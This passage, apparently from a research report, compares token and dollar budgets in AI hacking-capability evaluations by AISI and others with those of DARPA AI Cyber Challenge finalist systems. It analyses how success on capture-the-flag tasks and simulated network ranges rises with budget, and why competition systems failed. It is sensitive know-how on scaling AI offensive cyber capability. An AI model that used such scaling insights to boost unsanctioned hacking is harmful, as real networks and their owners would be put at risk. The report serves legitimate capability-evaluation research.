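| Lacrosse | $11 | $150 | 1,300 | 4.8 million | 0.2 million |
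| Average team | $212 | $960 | 5,500 | 70 million | 4.1 million |
| Five evaluation attempts | $50 | | | up to 250 million | |

Shellphish's model spending was about the same as the evaluation's, and 42-b3yond-6ug's was much lower. Lacrosse spent even less, but its system broke down early.

The $50 is an average over easy and hard tasks. AISI's most expensive run cost just under $60, so five attempts at a very hard task could cost up to $300, a little more than half of Team Atlanta's $555. Irregular's costs vary even more. Its runs averaged under $1 on easier challenges, up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 on a few hard ones. Five attempts at one of those would cost nearly as much as Team Atlanta spent on models per project.

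The competition allowed $50,000 in model credits, or about $940 per project. This per-project limit is roughly three times the most that five AISI attempts could have cost at the prices AISI paid.

The gap in model calls looks similar at first. DARPA's total on Carney's slides is 1.9 million calls, or about 5,100 for each team on each project. Kim and colleagues' counts add up to slightly more, so the table lists 5,500. An Irregular run allows 1,000 turns, so the average team made about as many calls per project as five full runs.

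But a call in the competition was usually much smaller than a step late in a long run. Team Atlanta's calls averaged about 5,900 input tokens, while a step in AISI's setup could use up to 130,000. At 130,000 tokens each, 1,000 steps would use nearly twice as many tokens as the average team used per project.

The order therefore reverses when all tokens count equally. AISI's limit allows 250 million tokens over five attempts, almost three times what Team Atlanta used per project on average and about the same as Trail of Bits' average. On a cyber range, which is a simulated network, AISI allowed ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. The total of up to a billion tokens for one range is eleven times Team Atlanta's average per project.

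The competition systems again have the larger budgets if we count only the text that models write. In the engineer's coding log discussed earlier, the model wrote about 180,000 of every 50 million tokens. If hacking agents write the same proportion, they write about 900,000 tokens in five full AISI runs. Team Atlanta's system wrote 13 times as many per project, and even 42-b3yond-6ug's wrote about one and a half times as many.

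Money is the best single scale of these because it costs more to write a token than to reread one, and prices reflect that, but it is still a rough scale. Team Atlanta paid an average of $6.20 per million tokens. If AISI's most expensive run used its full 50 million tokens, it cost less than $1.20 per million, probably because of caching. Five 50-million-token runs would cost $1,550 at Team Atlanta's average price.

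A dollar also buys different amounts of work from different models. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran models on Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks. DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per attempt and GPT-5.5 averaged 21, but the DeepSeek runs cost only 15% more.

The difference in dates may also explain part of the gap. The scored round took place in June 2025, and AISI's tests included models released that November. Roodman and Bye estimate that costs fall 13-fold a year, which would mean a fall of nearly two-thirds in five months. If that rate held for hacking, Team Atlanta's $555 would correspond to about $190 at the later date, which is about four times the evaluation's $50 rather than eleven times.

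### Hours, parallel agents and processors

The competition gave systems an average of eight hours per scored project, four times ExploitGym's limit of two hours per task. A system could also work on several parts of a project at once, so the number of agents matters as much as the hours.

The rate of model calls again gives a rough count of agents. If the five unscored projects were also open for an average of eight hours each, the 53 projects were open for 424 hours in total. Team Atlanta's system then made about 27 calls a minute for each open project, and the average team's made about 11. Single agents in Wang and colleagues' ExploitGym tests made 2.1 to 5.4 calls a minute. At those rates, Team Atlanta's calls correspond to 5 to 13 agents working continuously on each project, and the average team's to 2 to 5.

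An evaluator who runs five attempts in parallel has about as many agents running as the average finalist did. But evaluation attempts are isolated from one another, while the parts of a competition system could share what they found.

Processor time differs far more. Team Atlanta planned 18,000 core-hours for each project, at about 7 cents each. Evaluators seldom publish how many processor cores an agent can use, so this estimate assumes five attempts, each with a 16-core machine for six hours. Those 480 core-hours are less than 3% of Team Atlanta's plan and would cost about $32 at the same price. The evaluation would then cost $82 per task, and Team Atlanta's total of $1,950 per project would be 24 times as much.

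A search that starts in the right place can need much less processor time. Zhang and colleagues later fuzzed the harnesses that could reach the planted flaws, giving each harness 16 cores for up to six hours. Three complete passes took 8,906 core-hours, about half of what Team Atlanta had planned for a single project. Competitors didn't know which harnesses led to a flaw, so they had to search the others as well.

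### How a project differs from a task

Dividing by all 53 projects understates the per-project spending of teams whose systems stopped midway. The final had seven phases, and Zhang and colleagues found that Trail of Bits stopped gaining points after the third and Theori after the fourth. If the phases had equal numbers of projects and each system spent nothing after it stopped scoring, Trail of Bits' model spending would rise from $400 to about $930 per project, and Theori's from $217 to $380. Trail of Bits would then have spent much more per project than Team Atlanta.

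Those higher figures are probably overestimates, since a system can keep spending after it stops scoring. For example, Theori's system was still reporting model activity on first-phase projects during the third phase.

Part of the gap comes from repair, because competition systems had to fix flaws as well as find them, while a capture-the-flag task ends once the flag is found. Team Atlanta planned to spend about a quarter of its model credits on repairs and another 1% on judging alerts. If its spending followed that plan, finding flaws cost about $410 per project, about eight times the evaluation's $50.

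Attempting a repair is much cheaper when the model already has a proof of the flaw. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code proofs of all 63 planted flaws and ran it three times on each, for a total model bill of $119.53, or about $1.90 per flaw. Some of the repairs were wrong, and checking them took a person-week.

An evaluation task usually has one known solution, whereas a competition project could contain several flaws or none. Seven of the 24 codebases had no planted flaw, while the two projects based on PDFBox, a library for PDF files, had nine between them. Dividing model spending by the 63 planted flaws instead of by the number of projects gives about $470 per flaw for Team Atlanta and $180 for the average team. These figures are only slightly lower than the averages per project, so the choice of unit makes little difference overall.

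The number of harnesses makes a much larger difference. If every project included all of its codebase's harnesses, the 48 scored projects had about 780 in total, counting harnesses again when a codebase appeared in more than one project. On that count, Team Atlanta spent about $38 per harness on models and the average team about $14, both below the evaluation's $50 per task. But a harness is too small a unit for most projects, because Wireshark alone accounts for over 40% of the 780 and many harnesses had nothing to do with a given code change. The elevenfold difference is partly due to comparing a whole codebase, which is too large a unit, with a self-contained exercise.

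Easy tasks lower the evaluation's average cost per attempt, because a run ends as soon as the agent obtains the flag. Refusals can also lower it. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts, which cost $1.64 in total. An average that included such runs would show a very low cost per attempt, even though they didn't test the model's ability.

### From one dollar to $20,000

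Kassianik and colleagues' evaluation budgets are at the low end of the range. Most of their Cybench runs had a limit of $2.10, and each model attempted each of 39 tasks three times, so at that limit it could spend at most $6.30 per task. The total costs that Carlini and colleagues give for two targets, OpenBSD and FFmpeg, are at the high end.

| Target | Model spending per target | Relative to five AISI attempts |
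|---|---|---|
| Cybench task, GPT-5.5 | $1.09 | 0.02 |
| Cybench task, Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.43 | 0.05 |
| Cybench task, most the limit allows | $6.30 | 0.13 |
| AISI task, five attempts | $50 | 1 |
| Competition project, average team | $212 | 4 |
| Competition project, Team Atlanta | $555 | 11 |
| FFmpeg | about $10,000 | 200 |
| OpenBSD | under $20,000 | up to 400 |

In proportional terms, the costs of the two evaluations differ more from each other than AISI's does from the winning system's. Five AISI attempts cost 46 times as much as three GPT-5.5 attempts on Cybench, while Team Atlanta spent 11 times as much on models as AISI. The gap between the evaluations is partly due to easier tasks ending sooner, but even the full $6.30 is an eighth of $50.

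Token limits vary just as widely. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) includes Cybench results with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a twentieth of AISI's. One model reached that limit in only 19% of its failed attempts. A limit can therefore be far above what most runs use, so comparing limits alone would exaggerate the difference in actual spending.

The OpenBSD search cost up to 36 times as much as Team Atlanta spent on models per project, but its individual runs cost only about twice AISI's average. The search was much larger because it had 1,000 runs on different files, while an evaluator makes perhaps five attempts at one exercise.

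Anthropic's internal tests also use many runs, but far fewer per target. Carlini and colleagues describe one in which a model makes a single run at each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 open-source codebases, or about seven runs per codebase. If those runs also cost $20 each, the test would cost about $140 per codebase, less than the average competition team spent on models per project.

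Small-budget benchmarks, fuzzing and the largest commercial searches therefore account for the wide gaps, which range from about 25-fold to several hundredfold. A large-budget evaluation and a typical competition system are within a factor of about four in model spending, so the choice of unit can reverse which is larger. Spending per attempt differs least. An evaluator who already allows 50 million tokens per run would come closer to the scale of the OpenBSD search by starting many more runs on different parts of a large target than by lengthening each run.

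## How much does measured success rise with a larger budget?

On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. AISI reported this in March 2026, after it and Irregular had raised their token limits well above the usual ones. Newer models gain more than older ones, and success on these tasks was still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined. On some tests outside hacking, larger budgets bring almost no gain, and some hacking tasks also depart from the pattern.

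### Drawing a success curve

A success curve plots the share of attempts that have succeeded against the budget used so far. An evaluator can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs, without repeating them at each token limit, because a run that succeeds after 3 million tokens would have failed under a limit of 2 million and succeeded under a limit of 10 million. This assumes that the agent works the same way whatever its limit, but an agent that knows it has few tokens left might take shortcuts.

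McFadyen and colleagues define the curve in two steps. For attempt *i*, let *s*ᵢ be the final score, which on most tests is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let *κ*ᵢ be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. The curve for the single attempt is

*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The success curve is the average over all *N* attempts:

*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*ᵢ(*t*).

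Suppose five agents try the image hunt with a limit of 50 million tokens each. One produces a crash after 820,000 tokens, another after 3 million and a third after 30 million. The other two never produce one. The success rate is zero until 820,000 tokens, when it rises to 20%. It reaches 40% at 3 million tokens and 60% at 30 million.

The height of the curve at the limit is the score that most evaluations report. To judge whether a higher limit would have raised the score, McFadyen and colleagues also calculate the slope at the cap:

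*g* = (*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

The numerator is the gain in success rate over the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log₁₀ 2, about 0.301, converts it into a gain per tenfold increase, because tenfold is about 3.3 doublings. In the example, success rose from 40% at 25 million tokens to 60% at 50 million, so the slope is about 66 percentage points per tenfold increase. If the last crash had come at 20 million tokens instead of 30 million, the final score would be the same but the slope would be zero. With only five attempts, a single run can change whether the curve seems to have levelled off.

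McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if the slope is below 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, or less than 0.3 points over the last doubling.

### What each doubling adds

To show why budgets matter for security decisions, AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points from a budget 25 times larger (about 4.64 doublings), or about 5.4 points per doubling and 18 points per tenfold increase.

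Success rises by 5.4 points each time the token budget doubles, so the same gain takes 2 million more tokens per attempt when starting from 2 million and 25 million more when starting from 25 million. If that rate held, the model would need about 660 million tokens per attempt to reach 50%. AISI's most expensive run cost at most about $1.20 per million tokens if it used its whole budget, and at that price each such attempt would cost almost $800.

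Success rises by equal amounts per doubling of the budget only in the middle of a success curve. The line in this example, if extended, would reach zero at about 1 million tokens, although real models solve easy tasks with fewer. It would reach 100% at about 410 billion tokens, but success would level off below 100% if there were a task that the model could not solve at any budget.

### Hacking tasks with up to 50 million tokens

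For the March 2026 study, AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a selection of their private hacking tasks. The newer models gained more than the older ones and kept improving at the highest budgets, which were 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 steps at Irregular.

Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens produced the first solutions to about 8% of AISI's tasks. The average success rate could have risen by more or less than 8 percentage points, because it depends on how many attempts at each task succeed. These newly solved tasks would add 1.6 points if one in five attempts at each succeeded, and 8 points if every attempt did. The average would rise further if the larger budget also let more attempts succeed on tasks that other attempts had already solved.

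AISI raised the token limit and also used compaction, without which the agent could not have used all of the larger budget. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history, an agent fills a 200,000-token context window after 200 steps. By then it has processed about 20 million tokens, and it cannot use the remaining 30 million. The measured gain therefore comes from both the larger budget and a scaffold that lets the model use it.

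AISI acknowledges that it cannot precisely separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. But older and newer models used the same type of scaffold, so the difference in their results probably comes from the models. AISI did enough runs to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

McFadyen and colleagues used AISI's results for ten models, from OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 to Mythos Preview of April 2026. Each model made five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens by the definition above, which shows that none had completely levelled off. However, a model could meet that definition with only two extra successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens. Each model made 355 attempts, so one extra success adds 0.28 percentage points to its success rate. One success in that range gives a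 slope of 0.94, just below the threshold, and two give a slope of 1.9.

The differences between generations are better evidence that large budgets matter. McFadyen and colleagues compared the models' release dates with features of their curves, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the newer model has the higher value in every pair. The correlation was 0.94 both for success at 50 million tokens and for the average gain per tenfold increase in budget after a model's success rate had passed 5%. Newer models also tended to reach 5% on a smaller budget, but this correlation was weaker (−0.36).

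A higher curve can mean that a model solves new tasks, solves the same tasks more often, or solves them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues estimated all of these separately. Over the year that the ten models span, their fitted trends for the hacking tasks imply the following changes:

- **Reach**, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts, rose by about 49 points on tasks of average difficulty, and by more on harder ones.
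- **Reliability**, the success rate on the tasks within a model's reach, rose by about 22 points.
- **Efficiency** improved about fourfold, so the newest model wrote about a quarter as many tokens to solve a task.

The last figure counts only the text the models wrote, while the budget also includes the text they reread. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

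### Attacks on simulated networks

Budgets have a larger effect on cyber ranges, because an agent must complete many linked stages in one run. No model that AISI tested completed the 32-step range "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, even the models that regularly finish it with 100 million would have failed.

McFadyen and colleagues measured five models' average progress on this range with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still improving at 100 million. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopped progressing early in the attack, apparently because it lacked the skill to go further. The newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off at a high average, short of full completion.

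With five runs per model, one further step in one run between 50 million and 100 million tokens raises average progress by about 0.6 points, a slope of 2 points per tenfold increase in tokens. A plateau by this definition therefore means that none of the five runs completed another step in that interval. Mythos Preview's finished runs could not improve, so its plateau shows only that the unfinished runs made no further progress. AISI nevertheless expects performance on its ranges to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. Five runs on one range are too few to rule out further improvement, even for Mythos Preview.

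In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed the range "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, and the newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten. That version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

Newer models have solved harder ranges, at a cost well above AISI's average of $10 per capture-the-flag run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives results for Zero Energy, the range without a deliberately included route.

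| Model | Completed runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so the model would have scored zero instead of 100% under a two-hour limit like ExploitGym's. A spending limit of $100 per run would have turned at least half of each Astra model's successes into failures. The newer Astra model needed only about 40% as much money as its predecessor, so a limit that is too low for one model may be adequate for the next.

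These results come from versions with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so they do not show what the public can do with the models. AISI had not seen any model solve the range before. An evaluator cannot tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alone whether it needed more tokens or more skill. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed similarly across three new ranges, but neither completed AISI's hardest one. Those failures could also reflect too few tokens or too little skill. A success curve would help distinguish the two, since a run that is still completing new steps at the limit is a better candidate for a larger budget than one that stopped making progress halfway through.

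### Why limits cut off long tasks first

Tasks that take a person longer usually take an agent more tokens. AISI compared human time with token use on 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For each task, AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens from any model. Longer tasks still took more tokens, which suggests that they need more tokens because they contain more work, and not only because agents waste effort on them. A fixed token limit therefore barely affects short tasks but stops many attempts at long ones.

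AISI describes the relationship between task length and tokens as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, but does not state which of the two is raised to that power. Its round numbers fit only if it is tokens. According to AISI, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for one that takes an hour, and billions for one that takes a week. From a minute to an hour, task length grows 60-fold and tokens grow about 1,000-fold. If tokens were proportional to task length raised to a power of at most 1, they could grow no more than 60-fold.

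The relationship must therefore be approximately

*task length* = *c* × *tokens*^*k*, with *k* between 0.7 and 1.0.

The number of tokens needed is proportional to task length raised to the power 1/*k*, where 1/*k* is between 1 and 1.4, so a task twice as long needs 2 to 2.7 times as many tokens. The step from thousands to millions of tokens implies a *k* of about 0.6, slightly below AISI's range, but the imprecision of these figures could easily account for the difference.

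The power law could also explain the equal gains per doubling. Doubling the budget multiplies the length of the longest solvable task by a constant factor. If a test has as many tasks between one and two hours long as between two and four, and so on, each doubling makes about the same number of new tasks solvable. If most of the tasks were instead about the same length, success would rise steeply around one budget and stay nearly flat elsewhere.

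The newest models do not fit AISI's round numbers well. If an hour-long task needs at least a million tokens, a task of eight hours or more should need at least 8 million. Yet Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of that length on every attempt within a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt at that limit, and the sixth on every attempt without the limit.

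AISI acknowledges that variation around the trend is large and that tasks may require fewer tokens as models improve. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks, relied on estimates for the rest, and has few timings for the six longest. Task length therefore helps predict which tasks a limit will cut off first, but it is a poor guide to the exact budget a new model needs.

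### How budgets change time horizons

AISI estimates time horizons with a logistic fit, a standard way to model a probability that falls as tasks get longer. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *h* hours is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* ln *h*)),

where *a* reflects the model's overall ability and *b* shows how quickly success falls with length. Setting *p* to 80% gives a horizon of

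*h* = e^((*a* − ln 4) / *b*).

AISI can calculate a horizon for any budget from the same long runs by counting a success as a failure if it came after that budget was spent. A smaller budget turns more successes into failures, especially on long tasks, so the horizon shrinks.

Raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, made time horizons six or seven times as long. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate for the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. These increases correspond to horizons growing as the budget raised to a power of 0.60 to 0.65, which is close to the lower end of AISI's range when task length is calculated from tokens.

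The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. The longest task in AISI's set took 12 hours when it published its earlier horizon estimates, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. Success rates at large budgets are also so high that the estimate depends heavily on AISI's penalised fit, a method that discourages extreme values when there are few failures.

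Budgets also affect the estimated speed of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The trend is steeper because the extra tokens increase newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models' horizons. If the factor were the same for every model, the trend line would be higher but its slope would not change.

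AISI had previously estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. If that rate also held over the past year, a 60% steeper trend would mean doubling every 2.9 months. Over a year, horizons would grow about 17-fold instead of sixfold.

New models can change the estimate as much as a new budget can. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, even with the low limit. The trends rest on only a few models, so the 60% figure is best taken as evidence that low limits hide some progress, not as a precise correction for other estimates.

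### Where extra tokens bought little

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five tests that don't involve hacking and compared their success at the usual published budget and at a larger one. For the two software tests, the smaller budget is the upper end of the usual range. The last column shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Test | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points | Gain per doubling |
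|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The larger budget on TerminalBench is less than half a doubling above the usual one, which is the only reason the gain looks small. The gain per doubling is larger than on Humanity's Last Exam, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath result comes from 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of the others.

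Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench usually limit only output tokens, but the curves count all tokens, so the starting points in the table are somewhat too low. Correcting them would reduce the gain on Humanity's Last Exam and leave HealthBench nearly flat.

SWE-Bench Pro is the more serious counterexample because it also involves agents that write and run code over many steps. Its scores do rise with budget when budgets are small. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software tests by about 25%, but does not say whether this is in percentage points or a relative increase. Performance had mostly stopped improving by 16 million tokens.

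Few runs on SWE-Bench Pro came close to using the larger budget. When the evaluator told the models whether each answer was correct, 69% of runs succeeded, 31% ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, and only 0.3% used all 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues' scaffold stopped a run when a separate model judged at least three consecutive answers to be the same. Some of the stopped runs might have found a new approach if allowed to continue, but raising the token limit alone would not have helped. On TerminalBench, 13% of runs used up the budget under the same conditions, or about two in five of the runs that failed.

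HealthBench scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens for all six models. The models had no tools, so a longer run gave them no new information about the patient or the disease. Hacking agents, by contrast, can learn something from every command they run.

In March 2026, AISI noted that METR's results suggested gains at high token budgets might not extend to all software engineering tasks. By contrast, AISI reports that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test by METR and Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and made progress that earlier models could not. The work would have taken an engineer weeks. Whether a larger budget helps can therefore differ between tests in the same field, so an evaluator cannot assume a gain of 5 points per doubling for a new set of tasks.

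### Agents that know when they have succeeded

In AISI's tests with 50 million and 100 million tokens, the evaluator told the agents whether they had completed the task, which no one would tell a real attacker. This feedback could make larger budgets look more useful than they are, because an agent that learns its answer is wrong can keep searching when it might otherwise have stopped.

McFadyen and colleagues could not measure how feedback affects the gain from a larger budget on hacking tasks, because AISI had run those tasks only with feedback. They ran their other five tests both with and without it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from the larger budget was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. Feedback made little or no difference to the gain on FrontierMath (11.9 points with feedback, 11.4 without), TerminalBench (1.2 with, 1.3 without), or SWE-Bench Pro (0.3 either way).

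This pattern is reassuring for hacking evaluations. Models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam and could not check their answers, so the evaluator's verdict gave them information they could not get otherwise. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, they could run code and examine the results. A hacking agent can similarly confirm success without an evaluator when it causes a crash or captures a flag. On a range, it can test a stolen password by trying it on the next machine. McFadyen and colleagues likewise consider feedback most realistic where such an outside check already exists.

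Feedback can still save effort. On TerminalBench, models with feedback needed five answers to get 90% of the improvement from repeated answers, while models without it needed up to 14. Feedback also ends a run at the first success. Without it, the agent may continue after solving the task, which adds to the cost and can spoil the result. When McFadyen and colleagues scored runs without feedback by their first or last answer instead of their best, success rates fell on most tests. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. This problem matters less in hacking, because a captured flag remains valid whatever the agent does next.

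Success can be harder to confirm on real targets than in capture-the-flag tasks. On a defended network, trying a stolen password may set off an alarm. Logic flaws don't cause a crash that would confirm them, so spending more tokens may produce more reports that someone must check. Success curves from capture-the-flag tasks do not measure how many of those reports would be real.

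## Did the competition systems succeed through spending or through engineering?

Engineering, especially for reliability, explains more of the final ranking than spending does, so the finalists' results are a poor guide to how a model would do in an evaluation with a larger budget. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether a system kept working through the 143 hours. They also found that basic tools could find or repair about half of the planted flaws for a small fraction of what the teams spent.

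### Model spending and final rank

Ranking the seven teams by their spending on models gives the same order as ranking them by score, except that Theori and Fuzzing Brain swap places. The rank correlation is 0.96. If spending and score were unrelated, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance in about one in 700 competitions.

The table gives rank correlations for other kinds of spending and success, calculated from the teams' bills and results.

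| Teams ranked by | Score | Correct repairs | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model spending | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Cloud spending | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Total spending | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

With only seven teams, chance could easily produce any of the values below 0.6. The two high values show that model spending rose with repairs, which earned more points than any other kind of submission. Spending rose much less clearly with discoveries.

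Success may have caused the spending. A system usually starts writing a patch after finding a flaw, so discoveries lead to more model calls, while a system that breaks down halfway stops making them. If that explains the correlation, extra credits would not have raised anyone's score, and no team used up its credits.

Small changes would also have changed the ranking. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions, most of them sent in bursts on a few projects. Without accuracy penalties, it would have beaten Trail of Bits by 227 points to 220 while spending about half as much on models. 42-b3yond-6ug, whose submission software failed, averaged 4.7 points for each of its three correct repairs. Twenty more correct repairs at that average would have moved it from sixth place to fourth, with the second-lowest spending on models.

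### The systems that stopped working

Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven phases of the final and built most of its lead from the third phase onwards, when rivals were dropping out. Trail of Bits and Theori had been competitive until their systems stopped scoring. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a project based on Wireshark, a network analysis program, caused both failures. Its 47 compiled harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each, or roughly a terabyte in total, which was enough to crash a system that did not manage disk space carefully. This explanation is unconfirmed because the teams uploaded only some of their logs.

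The winner, Team Atlanta, had breakdowns too. Its system produced nothing on the Java projects based on Apache POI, although it kept sending signals that it was running. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes another failure, in the component that wrote the team's repairs. One project contained a broken link, a file that pointed to another file that did not exist. The set-up code tried to correct the link's date, failed and stopped, so three flaws that the system had already found went unrepaired. At the team's average of 5.5 points per repair, fixing them would have earned about 16 points.

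Other failures were small mismatches between a system and its target. One flaw crashed the program only on the second run of the same input. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but some systems ran theirs only once and threw away a valid proof. Another project had five separate flaws in a single function, and several systems discarded most of them as duplicates.

More money would have prevented few of these failures. Even when a limit caused a failure, the team had set that limit inside its own system. Team Atlanta allowed 30 minutes for repairing each flaw, and compiling Wireshark used up most of that time. Later, in the laboratory, one of the team's repair agents fixed a Wireshark flaw that the full system had failed to fix in the final.

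Most model evaluations avoid such problems because the evaluator prepares the environment, starts each attempt separately and can repeat one that crashes for technical reasons. A competition score therefore depends heavily on how a system handles problems that model evaluations try to exclude.

### What basic tools could do

Zhang and colleagues could not tell from the logs whether a team had missed a flaw through lack of ability or because of a breakdown. They therefore ran three basic techniques, rather than the teams' systems, on the 63 planted flaws in a laboratory where no other work was using the machines.

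| Technique | Starting information | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel fuzzing | the harnesses that lead to flaws | found 34 of 63 | 8,906 processor-hours |
| Minimal repair agent | a proof of each flaw | repaired 31 of 63 | $221.69 in model calls |
| Claude Code | a proof of each flaw | repaired 33 of 63 | $119.53 in model calls |

The fuzzing used no language model, and the researchers counted a flaw as found if any of three passes found it.

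The minimal agent searched the code, wrote a repair and tried again if the repair failed. It made three runs at each flaw, with up to three repairs per run. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was available during the competition. Its training data ended in October 2024, too early to include the organisers' flaws. Claude Code had the same information and number of runs. A program checked that each repair compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. Two experts then reviewed the repairs that passed and rejected 26 of the minimal agent's 57 and 20 of Claude Code's 53.

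At the 7 cents per core-hour Team Atlanta had planned for, the fuzzing would cost about $620, or $18 per flaw found. Claude Code's model bill comes to $3.60 per correct repair. Theori, the cheapest finalist, spent $935 per vulnerability and $1,590 per correct repair. Much of the difference is because the competitors also had to search harnesses and projects that led nowhere, while the fuzzers started at the right harnesses and the agents started with a working proof.

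Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying these basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. By a rough calculation, 34 proofs and 20 repairs correctly linked to those proofs would earn about 250 points at Team Atlanta's average points per success, enough for second place. But nobody entered such a system, and most teams found it difficult to keep their systems running for six days.

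### What the finalists' systems added

The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, including 22 that the fuzzing had missed. The other 32 were among the fuzzers' 34, so no team found the remaining two. Every finalist except Lacrosse found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing did not.

Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in projects where the organisers had supplied a code change. A model could read the change to see where to look, then work out an input that reached the faulty lines. Other flaws needed an input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, or one that was still dangerous after the program decompressed or decoded it. Random variation rarely produces such inputs, but a model can work out the format from the source code.

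Fourteen of the 22 were in Java projects, where fuzzing found only 4 of 23 flaws, compared with 30 of 40 in C. Java inputs tend to have stricter formats, many of the Java flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, and the fuzzers had poorer starting inputs.

Zhang and colleagues credit most of the added discoveries to language models. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain combined mostly ordinary fuzzing with models, and each found several flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug also had fuzzers that targeted chosen parts of the code, but in code changes these fuzzers found no flaws that the other teams had missed.

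Finding additional flaws did not require heavy spending on model calls. 42-b3yond-6ug found at least seven of them with $1,100 of model calls, though its collection of starting inputs may have helped.

Both approaches failed on some flaws. Two of these flaws needed inputs that would still work after several steps of encryption or similar scrambling, where a model's small errors add up. In a harness for PDF files, the fuzzers kept triggering the same easily reached hang and never got to the deeper flaws. No team's system temporarily fixed the hang so it could search past it.

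The finalists' engineering also improved repairs. Together the teams repaired 43 planted flaws, including 16 that neither laboratory agent could repair. They missed nine that at least one of those agents could repair, probably because their systems had no proof of the flaw, had too many repairs waiting or had already broken down. 84% of Team Atlanta's submitted repairs and 79% of Trail of Bits' were correct. In the laboratory, among repairs that passed the automatic checks, 62% of Claude Code's and 54% of the minimal agent's were correct. The more accurate systems tested each repair against several proofs, fuzzed the repaired program or had a model review the repair.

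Fuzzing might have found more than 34 flaws with more time, another fuzzer or better starting inputs, so that figure is a lower bound. Members of Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse helped write the study, and both the fuzzing set-up and the minimal agent came from Team Atlanta's software.

The study has no ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time and measures how much worse the system performs. The authors considered this too expensive because it would have meant moving seven very different systems onto one platform and paying for their model calls again. Without an ablation, nobody can tell how many of the 22 additional flaws depended on a particular model, tool or level of spending.

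### When do more attempts pay?

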